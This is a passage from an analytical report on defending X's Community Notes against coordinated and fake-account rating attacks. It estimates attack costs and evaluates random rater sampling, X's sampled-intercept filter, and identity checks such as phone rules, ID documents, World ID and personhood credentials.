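That check covers only the division that the model already measures, and not trust in institutions, the second division that *Two Fault Lines* found. A one-dimensional model has no separate term for distrust of institutions, so it may count objections that stem from it as failures to recognise quality. Those objections would also enlarge the rater's residuals and reduce their weight under residual-stability weighting. Goyal and colleagues repeated some of their tests with two viewpoint dimensions and found similar savings in ratings, but those tests didn't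 measure which groups gained or lost influence.

A lone expert faces a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who notices a flaw others have missed will gain influence once later raters agree. But if later raters never agree, the expert's ρ falls, just as it would if the expert were wrong.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that protects minorities more directly. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want incompatible things. The protocol can do this because users decide separately whom to deal with, so each group can rely on its own members' experience. Community Notes, however, has to make one decision for everyone about whether to display a note under a post.

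## Random sampling of raters and the price of an attack

Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, so a tiny group can supply a large share of the ratings on a single note. Ten accounts are less than 0.001% of the 1,153,498 raters in X's dataset from June 2025. But the typical note that X displayed between November 2025 and August 2026 had 57 ratings, according to Laprevotte, so ten more would make up about 15% of the new total. If X had picked 57 raters at random for each note, the same ten accounts would have supplied about one rating for every 2,000 notes.

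Both documented campaigns depended on raters being free to choose which notes to rate. The five accounts in the British election targeted notes on Conservative posts, and the Telegram channel told its subscribers which note to vote down. Honest contributors also choose what to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* finds that the most active contributors are selective about what they rate and much more politically polarised than contributors in general.

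In population sampling, the platform picks raters at random, asks them to rate a particular note, and scores their answers separately. An attacker can't send accounts to a chosen note, and so needs to own so many that some are invited by chance.

### The price of one note

Selvam and colleagues estimate what it costs to promote one note:

cost = model training + (votes needed × accounts per vote × cost per account) + (votes needed × cost per vote)

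| Term | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | About $0 | Processing the text of every note costs at most $20, and free allowances cover it |
| Votes needed | 10 | The manipulation resistance score of a vulnerable note |
| Accounts per vote | 1 | Any contributor can rate any note |
| Cost per account | $3 a month | A cheap prepaid phone plan |
| Cost per vote | $0.05 | Ten seconds at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour |

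The total is 10 × 1 × $3 for accounts plus 10 × $0.05 for votes, or $30.50. This is the price of moving the core score, not counting X's other safeguards.

Selvam and colleagues built the model to compare defences, and it does this well because accounts make up 98% of the total cost. A puzzle that made each vote ten times as expensive would add only $4.50 to the total and would also annoy honest raters. X can't make model training much more expensive without publishing less data. Requiring more votes would raise the price but delay good notes. The remaining options are to raise the cost of each account, which depends on identity checks, or the number of accounts needed for each vote.

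### What the $30 leaves out

The formula counts only the votes on the target note, not the earlier ratings that give each account its viewpoint. Each simulated account cast 100 of those earlier ratings, so ten accounts would need 1,000, which would cost $50 at five cents each. At the 1.5 minutes per rating that R Street assumes, they would take 25 hours and cost about $420.

Contributors' accounts must also be at least six months old. An attacker who paid for ten phone plans for those six months would spend $180 instead of $30, so the first note might cost between $230 and $600. Someone who already had old accounts would pay less. X also admits new contributors each week through what its representative called a "fair and randomized process" in testimony published by openparliament.ca. An attacker can't count on having ten accounts ready by a particular date, although a random draw should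 admit the attacker's accounts at the same rate as anyone else's.

Reusing accounts lowers the price per note. If ten accounts promoted 100 notes in a month, the phone plans would cost $30 and the votes $50, or 80 cents a note. But reuse is risky because X checks for accounts that appear to coordinate their ratings. A group that lost its accounts after each attack would have to pay for new ones and wait for them to age.

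Honest raters who object once a note appears also raise the price of an attack. Selvam and colleagues didn't include the cost of either these objections or detection in their estimate. The estimate is good evidence that expense alone won't stop a determined attacker from moving the core score of one vulnerable note, but much weaker evidence about the cost of a long campaign.

### One invitation in a hundred

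Suppose that only invited raters' votes count, and each account has a 1% chance of an invitation to rate a given note. An attacker then needs an average of 100 accounts for each vote, so ten votes take 1,000 accounts:

10 × 100 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $3,000.50

The number of invitations varies, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts would get fewer than ten about 46% of the time. To have a 95% chance of getting at least ten, the attacker would need roughly 1,570 accounts, which would cost about $4,700.

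An attacker who has paid for 1,000 accounts can reuse them on other notes, since each draw will invite about ten of them. At 100 notes a month, the price falls to $30.50 a note, compared with 80 cents without sampling. Sampling therefore deters an attacker with one target more than an attacker with hundreds, although the latter still needs $3,000 a month to start.

Large pools of accounts might also be harder to spot under this system. Any two of the accounts would be invited to rate the same note only about once in 10,000 notes, so software that looks for accounts rating together would have little data to work with.

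Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard for language models, shows a similar effect. The site chooses which two models a visitor sees, so the simulated attack on Gemini's ranking took about 65 conversations for each useful vote. But a single account could keep starting new conversations until the target model appeared. Random selection is a stronger defence when an account gets only one chance to be selected for each note.

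### The filter X deployed

Counting only invited raters would discard most of the ratings that Community Notes now receives. If X kept a random 1% of the 57 ratings on a typical displayed note, the note would usually have one rating or none, so X would have to persuade many more people to rate notes they hadn't come across.

X chose a milder version, which it developed with Selvam and colleagues. Everyone can still rate any note, and the ordinary score still decides whether a note qualifies. X also calculates a second intercept from ratings it solicited through notifications or the "Needs Your Help" feed. If this intercept is much lower than the ordinary one, X keeps the note hidden.

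The filter applies when a note has at least eight sampled ratings, with at least two from each side of the viewpoint line. It blocks the note if the sampled intercept is 0.30 or lower and more than 0.15 below the ordinary intercept.

| Ordinary intercept | Sampled intercept | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Displayed |
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Blocked |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Displayed |
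| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Blocked |

A note that attackers have pushed just above 0.40 can therefore pass the filter with a sampled score of about 0.25. The notes that are easiest to promote are already close to the display threshold. If invited raters scored such a note about the same as other raters had before the attack, the filter would usually let it through. It should work far better against the promotion of a plainly bad note.

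The filter's effect on good notes depends on how heavily X penalises small samples. Laprevotte found that 90.8% of sampled raters' ratings of displayed notes were Helpful, counting only Helpful and Not Helpful ratings. If each sampled rater had a 90.8% chance of approving, a group of eight would include three or more objectors about 3% of the time. With four raters on each side and the simplified penalties from earlier examples, three objectors are enough to bring the sampled intercept below 0.30. With the heavier fixed penalties of X's main scorer, a single objector would bring it down to 0.25, and the filter would block more than half of these notes. The filter therefore needs lighter penalties than the main scorer to be usable with eight ratings.

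Selvam and colleagues give no figures for how many notes the filter has blocked, or how many of those were bad.

### The chance of getting into the sample

Suppose attackers have pushed a one-sided note above the display threshold, and eight invited raters then judge it. Six raters at −0.5 find it helpful and two at +0.5 don't. Under the simplified penalties, the sampled intercept is 0.16, so the filter blocks the note. If the attackers control one of the two accounts at +0.5 and use it to rate the note Helpful, the sampled intercept rises to 0.36 and the note passes. If they control both and do the same, it rises to 0.55.

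How often this happens depends on the attacker's share *p* of the sampled pool. If the eight raters are independent random draws, the chance that the attacker controls none of them is (1 − *p*)⁸, and the chance of exactly one is 8*p*(1 − *p*)⁷. With a 1% share, the chance of two or more is

1 − 0.9227 − 0.0746 = 0.0027, or about 0.3%

The table gives the chances for larger shares, the number of accounts an attacker would have to add to a pool of 1,153,498, and what those accounts would cost at $3 a month each.

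| Attacker's share of the pool | At least one of eight ratings | At least two of eight | Accounts needed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.3% | 11,700 | $35,000 |
| 5% | 34% | 6% | 60,700 | $182,000 |
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 128,200 | $384,000 |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | 288,400 | $865,000 |

These figures slightly overstate the attacker's chances, because a sampled account helps most when it is on the side that lacks support. Even so, the protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share grows. Going from 1% to 10% makes the attacker about 70 times as likely to control two ratings.

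Few campaigns could add 128,000 eligible accounts, although the suspected bot farm that X announced in August 2026 had more accounts than that in total.

### Who answers the invitation

The table assumes that everyone X invites is equally likely to respond. Most people ignore most notifications, whereas an attacker's software can answer every one. If only 10% of honest raters responded and the attacker always did, an attacker with 1% of the invited accounts would supply

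0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9.2%

of the answers. The chance of controlling at least two of eight ratings would rise from 0.3% to 16%. The 10% response rate is invented, but the problem is real at any rate well below 100%. X could reduce it by limiting how many invitations an account may answer, or by giving less weight to accounts that always respond. Either rule would also affect its most conscientious volunteers.

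Voluntary response also brings back some of the self-selection that sampling should remove, because contributors who care strongly about a subject are more likely to answer a notification about it. Laprevotte treats sampled ratings as more objective than ordinary ones, since people who come across a note in their own feed probably already have a view of the topic. That is reasonable, but sampled ratings are still not fully objective when people can decline to rate.

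Small communities are much cheaper to infiltrate. X told the Canadian parliament that more than 30,000 Canadians had enrolled as contributors. If X sampled raters from a pool of 30,000, an attacker could make up 1% of the enlarged pool with about 300 accounts, for $900 a month, and 10% with about 3,300, for $10,000 a month. X can't avoid this by sampling worldwide, because raters need to understand the post's language and usually its politics.

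The filter needs eight sampled ratings to work, and many notes don't get that many. Laprevotte compared two alternative publication rules by looking at the notes that only one of them would have added to X's own selection. Only 5.5% of one rule's notes and 28.8% of the other's had at least three usable sampled ratings. X hadn't displayed these notes, and displayed notes may well collect more. But an attack on an obscure note could succeed before eight invited raters had seen it.

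### Blocked notes stay blocked

The sampled score can only keep a note hidden, so X's filter does not restore notes that coordinated raters have suppressed. Truong and colleagues found that such raters could suppress targeted notes across a whole simulated platform.

This gap is serious because blocking is the cheaper attack. Laprevotte simulated coordinated accounts with established positions on the viewpoint line, using 10,000 notes still waiting for display and 10,000 that the core scorer had published. The table adds Selvam and colleagues' price of $3.05 for one account and one vote.

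| Accounts | Price | Waiting notes promoted | Displayed notes taken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.05 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | $15.25 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | $30.50 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | $61.00 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

One account could take down almost a quarter of the displayed notes, while it took ten to promote fewer than a fifth of the waiting ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Laprevotte's version of the core scorer reproduces X's decisions only moderately well, and the simulation leaves out X's detection software and honest raters' reactions. But the difference between the columns is too large for those simplifications alone to explain.

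X could also use sampling to find good notes that it would otherwise miss. If a note scored 0.37 overall but 0.57 among invited raters, the difference would suggest that self-selected raters had voted it down, and X could display it or at least ask more people to rate it. Sampled ratings do seem able to identify such notes. Laprevotte's publication rule would have added 35,945 notes to X's selection, and sampled raters approved of them 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published.

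Such a rule would be riskier than the present filter. An attacker with two accounts in a sample of eight can currently do no more than stop the filter from blocking a note that already has a high ordinary score. If sampled ratings could also promote notes, the same two accounts might be enough to get a bad one displayed. X would probably need a sample much larger than eight before using it to promote notes.

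### Speed against security

Most ways of making promotion harder also make X slower to display good notes. With a higher threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings, notes have to wait for more ratings, which many never receive. Laprevotte looked at older notes that had failed only one core test, the 0.40 threshold, and would have passed it with more ratings like the ones they had. Of these notes, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day, and 68.8% received none after their third.

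Laprevotte's rule runs alongside X's scorer and displays notes earlier. He also measured the effect of making it more cautious by adding a margin, so that a note must still qualify after losing one or two strong supporting ratings.

| System | Extra notes displayed | Median timing compared with X | Promoted by five accounts | Taken down by one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's core scorer | None | Same | 4.0% | 24.4% |
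| With the faster rule | 35,945 | 0.88 hours earlier | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Margin of one rating | 19,927 | 0.17 hours earlier | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Margin of two ratings | 10,141 | 0.37 hours later | 7.0% | 13.3% |

The faster rule made it more than four times as easy to promote a note and more than four times as hard to block one. Each additional rating required as a precaution partly reversed both changes and reduced the gain in speed. A platform therefore can't choose a safe setting without deciding whether it is more worried about false notes appearing or true ones disappearing.

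Population sampling eases this conflict somewhat, because X can check a note without tightening the requirements for every other note. As deployed, it adds no general delay, since a note with too few sampled ratings skips the check. Requiring eight sampled ratings before display would prevent notes from skipping it, but would also hold back every note whose invitations went unanswered.

Random sampling takes up volunteers' attention, which Miller and colleagues treat as finite. How much it takes depends on which notes get a sample. Contributors wrote about 2,900 notes a day in the period Laprevotte studied. Getting eight sampled ratings for each note would take about 233,000 invitations a day at a 10% response rate, so every rater in the pool would receive one about every five days. X displayed only about 310 of those notes a day. If it sent invitations only for notes that were about to appear,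 each rater would receive one about every six or seven weeks.

X could send those invitations while it holds a qualifying note before display, which it already does for at least 30 minutes. That hold is short compared with the median delay between a misleading post and a helpful note, which ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) puts at more than 15 hours. But most of a post's views come in its first few hours, so if the fastest notes were delayed by even another half-hour, some readers would miss the correction.

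## Identity checks and proof of personhood

An attacker who wants to cast ten ratings on a note currently needs ten phone plans. If X could be sure that every contributor was a different person, the attacker would need ten people, which would be much harder to arrange. But X would need some way to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

### Why a network can't count its own members

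Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that members of a large network can't reliably do this counting among themselves. The paper, which gave sybil accounts their name, concerned systems that store copies of a file on several computers so that one bad machine can't destroy it. That protection fails if the computers are really one machine using several names.

Without a trusted authority, members can test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses up a limited resource. If the task is a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, an attacker with the computing power of 500 laptops can pass as 500 newcomers. If newcomers receive their puzzles at different times, even one laptop can create any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another. CAPTCHAs use human effort as the limited resource, but *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports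 that bots can forward them to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent.

Members can also vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs 50 members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets 50 identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that such methods work only if everyone has nearly the same resources, the whole network tests all identities at the same moment, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for them than there are bad members. He thought these conditions were unrealistic in any large system.

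Many systems depend on an outside authority, sometimes implicitly. X's phone rule, for example, depends on phone companies to make numbers scarce. Douceur warned that an unrelated change to such a mechanism can weaken the systems that rely on it, and cheap virtual phone numbers have weakened phone checks in this way. An authority must also make sure that each person gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for doing this.

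### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

A platform could instead accept that people will have several accounts and look for a voting rule that gives them no reason to use more than one. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof. Majority voting isn't, because a second vote can change the winner.

Conitzer showed in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) that this requirement severely limits how a voting rule can respond to votes. He considered rules that treat all options alike and never make someone worse off for voting. With two options, the most responsive false-name-proof rule of this kind chooses an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

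Community Notes treats its two outcomes differently because a note stays hidden by default. X could avoid the coin flip by showing a note only if at least one person finds it helpful and nobody objects. Under that rule, a second account would give a rater no extra influence, but a single person could block any note.

Results improve if extra identities cost something, as Wagman and Conitzer found in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008). In their model, each person's first vote is free, and each further vote costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. When both options have some votes, the best false-name-proof rule chooses the leading option with probability

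1/2 + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

If *c* is 0.15, an option leading by 5 votes to 2 wins 95% of the time. One more vote would raise its chance of winning by at most 0.15, which is no more than the vote costs. In a large electorate, the lead is usually big enough that the majority's choice is certain to win.

A typical displayed note has only 57 ratings, though, and may matter a great deal to someone. Suppose an extra account and vote cost $3.05 and the raters split 45 to 12. If the outcome is worth $305 to an attacker, *c* is 0.01 and the majority wins 83% of the time. If it is worth $30,500, *c* is 0.0001 and the majority wins only 50.3% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. X doesn't use such a rule, and no platform would want to display notes by lottery. But the calculation shows why a $3 account price can't protect a decision worth thousands of dollars to somebody.

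Groups are a bigger problem because two people can split the cost of an extra vote and both benefit from it. A rule that is safe against individuals may therefore not be safe against groups. When Wagman and Conitzer required that no group could gain from extra votes, the best rule became almost unresponsive to votes. With *c* at 0.1, an option with 60% support wins only about 54% of the time, whether a thousand people vote or a million.

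### Six ways to check

| Check | What an attacker needs for each extra account | Whom it excludes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and phone number | A six-month-old account and a phone plan, about $3 a month | New users and people without a trusted carrier | A phone number |
| Payment | The fee and a card, possibly a virtual one | People who can't afford it or have no card | Payment details |
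| Government document | A stolen, bought or faked document | About 850 million people without official identification | Legal identity |
| Social graph | Connections to honest people | Newcomers and people with few connections | Who knows whom |
| World ID | Another person's face and irises | People who can't reach a scanner or refuse a scan | Face and iris images, at enrolment |
| Personhood credential | Another person's credential, or one from another issuer | Anyone whom no accepted issuer covers | Only that the holder is a person |

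X requires each contributor to have a different phone number, and says this is meant to prevent large numbers of sockpuppet contributors. Twitter's original rule accepted only American carriers, which excluded most of the world. Selvam and colleagues note that X could require older accounts or vet carriers more strictly, but that this would exclude legitimate contributors. If X required accounts to be a year old, an attacker paying for ten phone plans throughout would spend $360 before casting a vote, up from $180. The extra $180 is a small obstacle, and the rule would exclude everyone who joined in the past year.

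Meta also requires an account to be at least six months old, but contributors can turn on two-factor authentication instead of verifying a phone number. That protects an account from theft but doesn't show that its owner has no others, since one authenticator app can serve many accounts. Although Meta may have other ways to spot duplicates, its published rule does less than X's to prevent them.

Charging raters a fee is a poor identity check because it deters poor people more than well-funded attackers. A fee of $10 a month would raise the monthly price of ten accounts from $30 to $130 for an attacker, while an honest volunteer would have to pay $120 a year to do unpaid work.

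### Documents that thieves already have

Document checks usually require a photo of a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie. Adler and colleagues report that attackers can buy photos of people holding up their passports, and that AI can increasingly produce images that pass.

Companies that collect identity documents become targets for theft. In September 2026, McConvey reported in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* on a breach allegedly traced to IDScan.net, a company that scans identity documents. An attacker with such scans has both names and pictures to submit. Checking that a licence is genuine doesn't stop the attacker from using someone else's to join Community Notes. A live face check should help, but only if it can tell the licence's owner from an AI-generated video.

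Attackers can also use stolen personal details to get into accounts that honest people already have. This happened to nearly 500 customers of the American version of Polymarket, a betting site, in late July 2026, according to *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026). Someone who tried to register with a customer's personal information, such as a Social Security number, reportedly landed in that customer's account. A similar flaw in a rating system would be especially useful to an attacker because the hijacked accounts would already have genuine histories and established viewpoints.

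### Using friendships as evidence

Social-graph methods examine connections between accounts instead of identity documents. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) presents one such method. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and connect them to one another, but persuading real people to form relationships with them is slow. The fake accounts therefore tend to form a cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilGuard limits how many identities can be accepted through those links, though it doesn't guarantee one account per person.

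Detecting sybils from social links works only if the links represent real trust. Following someone on X takes one click, so follower links would be poor evidence of trust. Asking contributors to name people they actually know would provide better evidence, but it would also give X a map of who associates with whom. A small language community might also look like a sybil cluster, because its members mostly know one another and few outsiders.

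### World ID in offices and courts

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, uses a spherical device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises. If the person hasn't enrolled before, World issues them a World ID. A signed copy of the face image stays on their phone for later checks.

World made a version for business users of Zoom generally available in October 2026. It compares the Orb's image with a fresh selfie and the video feed, then displays a "Human" badge (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). World also announced a deal with Tinder in April and is offering Orbs to employers. A suite of tools for banks followed, though no bank has been named as a customer. Neither X nor Meta lists World ID among its requirements for contributors.

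Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. The project has given its own cryptocurrency to people who agree to a scan. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court found that this had induced people to consent and ordered the deletion of biometric data collected in the country. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October, calling the tokens "undue influence". Indonesia also suspended the project in 2025. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered scanning to stop in 2024, finding the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

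These disputes matter for security as well as privacy. If a modest payment persuades many people to have their eyes scanned, another might persuade some of them to let someone else use the resulting credential.

### Credentials that don't carry a name

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, a form of proof of personhood that doesn't have to use biometrics. A government, for example, could offer one to everybody with a tax number. The design has two requirements:

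1. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and checks periodically that the original holder still has it.
2. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service. Nobody can connect those pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

To join Community Notes, a person would use their phone to send a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof would show that they hold a valid credential and haven't already used it to become a contributor, without revealing anything else. X wouldn't learn the person's name, and the issuer wouldn't learn that they had joined.

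If X later suspended the account, the person couldn't use the same credential to open another. That would make software for detecting coordinated raters more effective, since attackers could no longer replace lost accounts for a few dollars. But an honest contributor whom the software wrongly flagged could lose their only way to take part, so X would need a good appeals process.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. But if X accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, one person could hold five accounts. Two people could then supply ten ratings, and one person could approve a note from both sides of the viewpoint line. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but would let that issuer exclude people from Community Notes.

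### Four hard cases

The table estimates how much each check would help if it worked as intended.

| Check | Rented or sold credentials | A verified person's AI agent | A state that issues identities | A movement of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and phone number | Little help | No help | Helps if X rejects the state's carriers | No help |
| Payment | No help | No help | No help | No help |
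| Government document | Some help if repeated | Limits each person to one account | No help against the state's own documents | No help |
| Social graph | Little help, since a sold account keeps its links | Little help | Some help, since invented citizens need real friends | No help |
| World ID | Some help with repeated face checks | Limits each person to one account | Some help, since the state needs real people | No help |
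| Personhood credential | Some help if it expires | Limits each person to one account per issuer | Depends on which issuers X accepts | No help |

**Renting.** Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can verify themselves and then hand over the account. Repeated checks make this less convenient. For example, World's Zoom badge lasts 24 hours by default, so a person renting out their identity would have to take a new selfie each day. But employers can extend the badge to 30 days, and a 30-day limit on X would require only one selfie a month.

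If people rented out their credentials for $20 a month, an invented but plausible price, ten accounts would cost $200 a month instead of $30, and controlling 1% of the raters X samples would cost about $234,000 instead of $35,000. That would be too expensive for most individuals, but not for a government or a large company. Renting credentials is also riskier than buying phone plans, because anyone who rents one out could reveal the scheme.

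**Delegating to an AI agent.** A personhood check establishes who opened an account, but that person may let an AI agent choose its ratings. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this, such as activity at all hours, but accept that services may struggle to catch people who hand over their accounts after signing up. One dishonest person with one AI-run account can't do much. It is a harder problem when 10,000 honest people delegate their ratings to the same model, because those ratings all share its errors.

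Some identity companies now support delegation to AI agents. World's tools for banks, for example, include verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). A bank mainly needs to know that a real customer authorised a payment, but Community Notes needs the person's own judgment, which proof that they authorised an agent doesn't provide.

**A state as issuer.** Douceur concludes that identity checks need a trusted authority, but a government that wants to manipulate notes can't be trusted in that role. It could create 128,000 citizens on paper and make up 10% of X's contributor pool without renting anything. Audits might catch a country that had issued more credentials than it has adults, but 128,000 extra would be hard to notice in a large country. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could refuse credentials to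 dissidents. This would remove honest raters from one side while the government added false ones to the other.

X could reject credentials from governments it distrusts, but this would also exclude the real citizens who are best placed to judge notes about those governments. Iris scans or other biometric checks by an outside company are better because a state can't produce biometrics for people who don't exist. The state could still order soldiers or civil servants to enrol, though, and the company might issue false credentials.

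The Telegram subscribers whom Shadow of Ezra asked to vote down a note could have passed every check in the table. A perfect identity system might even give a movement like this more influence by removing rivals who relied on fake accounts.

### Anonymity against one person, one rating

X displays contributions under automatically generated aliases. Selvam and colleagues say that requiring verified real-world identities would conflict with this commitment to anonymity, which is meant to prevent retaliation against fact-checkers.

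The danger is greater for raters than for most anonymous users because X publishes their ratings. Anyone who connected an alias to a name would learn every note that person had rated, including notes about their employer, their government or a violent local group. A contributor must therefore trust every company that handles their documents never to suffer a breach, and the events of September 2026 give them little reason to. Even if no breach occurs, fear of one could lead people who criticise a powerful official to stop rating, while the official's supporters would have no reason to leave. Notes correcting that official would then lose support they need, and identity checks could suppress the same notes that coordinated raters now block.

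People who favour one person, one rating can reply that anonymity already protects the powerful. An official with fifty fake accounts can anonymously vote down a correction, leaving the honest volunteers who wrote and approved it with no remedy. Nearly 18 million bot-generated comments compromised an American public consultation on internet regulation in 2017, according to Adler and colleagues, and sincere commenters had no way to separate themselves from the bots. Community Notes makes a stronger claim than a comment page does, namely that people who usually disagree found a note helpful, and that claim is false if one person produced the agreement.

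The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a platform can check that each rater is a separate person without learning who they are. Personhood credentials are designed for this, and in principle they would satisfy both sides. But a contributor in an authoritarian country can't inspect the cryptography and may reasonably distrust any credential issued after a passport check. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people must also feel anonymous before they will speak freely. The credential also doesn't hide other identifying clues, such as someone's browser details or a distinctive pattern of ratings.

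X could make credentials optional and use them only where they help most, for example by keeping its present rules for ordinary ratings but drawing its random samples from contributors who hold a credential. An attacker would then need real people to get into the samples, while people afraid to enrol could still write and rate notes. But those people would be missing from the samples, so X would have to check whether credentialed raters judged politically dangerous notes differently before letting them block one.
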